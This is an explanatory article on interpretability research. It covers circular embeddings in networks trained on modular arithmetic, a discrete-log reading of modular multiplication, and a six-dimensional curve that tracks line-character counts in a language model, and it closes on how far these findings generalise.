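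The second network also had three circles that look like the others in a plot of the embeddings but barely affected its accuracy. Their numbers are spaced differently, which brings together the pairs that lie opposite each other on the three main circles and so makes up for the Pizza's weakness. The network was right 99.7% of the time with only the main circles, 16.7% with only the extra three, and always with all six. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the extra circles formed early, when the network needed them, and that it later stopped relying on them.

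*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) disputes how different the Clock and the Pizza are. It reports that neurons in both kinds of network respond to numbers at roughly regular intervals. One group of neurons in a Pizza network responds to about every fourth number, and other groups have other intervals. Together, the groups narrow the possibilities down to one answer, much as you can identify a number below 12 from its remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. On this view, both networks carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem but differ in the low-level details.

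The two accounts are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels. The shared description may be more useful for understanding how neural networks tend to solve the problem. But one still needs to know whether a network is a Clock or a Pizza to predict which sums it will get wrong after losing some of its circles.

### Structure that appears only in the right order

A plot can also look like noise because the researcher has arranged the inputs in the wrong order. Earlier researchers had found that networks trained on modular multiplication seemed to use every frequency, without the few clear circles that appear in those trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) traced this to the order of the numbers.

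On a clock with 113 hours, every number except zero is a power of 3, so two such numbers can be multiplied by adding their exponents. For example, 9 × 27 = 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ = 243, which leaves a remainder of 17 when divided by 113. Nguyen therefore sorted the numbers by exponent and repeated the analysis on the same trained network. Four frequencies now stood out in the embeddings, and 496 of the 512 hidden neurons responded almost entirely to a single frequency. None had done so when the numbers were in their ordinary order.

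Nguyen concludes that the network turns multiplication into addition and then uses the Clock. The patterns fit this well, but the evidence comes from inspecting the network's embeddings and activations without altering them. Removing frequency 47, one of the network's four frequencies (2, 8, 47 and 56), could test the proposed algorithm. Under that algorithm, an answer whose exponent is off by Δ should receive a score made up of the terms cos(2πkΔ/112), one for each frequency k. When Δ = 56, the answer is the negative of the correct one, and the term is 1 for the three even frequencies and −1 for 47. For 9 × 27, the correct answer is 17 and its negative is 113 − 17 = 96. Only frequency 47 separates the two, so removing it should leave the network unable to tell each answer from its negative.

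### A curve that counts characters

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) drew and then tested a curve in a full-sized language model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Many texts have lines of limited width, and a model predicting such a text has to predict when a new line starts. It receives only tokens, which differ in length, so it needs to track how many characters the current line contains.

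A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, even though the model does not store the count along one straight axis. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the second-layer activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and ran PCA on the 150 averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. The averages formed a continuous curve that twists through these six dimensions and looks rather like a helix in the first three. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a good compromise, because a single axis would not keep the counts distinct enough and a separate dimension for every count would take up too much room.

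The 95% figure refers to the averages, not to individual tokens. Averaging over many tokens with the same count cancels most of the other information they carry, so the count can stand out even if it makes up only a small part of the layer's variance. This avoids the variance problem, but only for researchers who already know which quantity to average by. Gurnee and colleagues first tried probing and patching without a map of the model's features. They made little progress because they were looking for quantities that the model does not represent cleanly, such as a blend of the current position and the line width. They then used features from a sparse dictionary to find the right quantities.

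The interventions tested whether the model uses the curve. Removing the leading components from one early layer greatly increased the model's error when the next token was a line break but had little effect otherwise. General damage to the layer would have affected other tokens too.

A second experiment changed the count itself. In a text with lines of at most 50 characters, the last line had reached 42, and the next word was "aluminum". With the space before it, the word would bring the line to 51, so the model starts a new line. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average for the original count with the average for another count c:

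h' = h − μ₄₂ + μ_c

They did this in three neighbouring layers and for the last two tokens, to keep the two counts consistent. Changing only the six dimensions of the curve was enough to change whether the model broke the line. If the model's count were exact, the word would fit at any count up to 41. But probes for the count had a typical error of about 5 characters, so a sharp switch at that point would be unlikely.

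Other features could share the same six dimensions, so removing those dimensions could damage more than the count. Gurnee and colleagues think this is less likely here, because the count is active at nearly every token and leaves little room for other features. They also traced how attention heads, the parts of the model that compare one position with another, rotate the curve for the current count to align it with a similar curve for the line width. The match is strongest when the line is nearly full. They used this finding to construct character sequences that disrupt the model's estimate of where the line ends, which they compare to visual illusions.

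### How far such geometry generalises

Networks can solve even modular addition without circular embeddings. Zhong and colleagues trained many one-layer transformers with different widths and amounts of attention, and only 34% of those that solved the task perfectly had circular embeddings. Among networks with two to four layers, the share was between 6% and 12%. The other networks had embeddings that formed lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers did not work out their algorithms in detail. These shares depend on the settings they tried, but circular embeddings, the best-understood case, were a minority in this collection. Nguyen found more agreement for multiplication, where about 80% of training runs with different random seeds led to the same mechanism.

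Gurnee and colleagues are more optimistic about curves in language models. They report similar shapes for the line width, the length of a token, the number of characters left and other concepts with a natural order. They also show that such ripples are the best arrangement in a simple physical model. But they warn that their approach takes a lot of researchers' time and becomes difficult for concepts that nobody can describe with a few numbers. The task may explain why their results are so clear, since even very small language models can do it. Most categories in a medical ontology have no obvious order for plotting a curve.

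Researchers also tend to study in depth the cases where they have already seen structure. Lampinen and colleagues compare this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. The circle and the character count were prominent enough to find and simple enough to describe, so these successes give little idea of how much of a network's computation takes place in directions no one has plotted.
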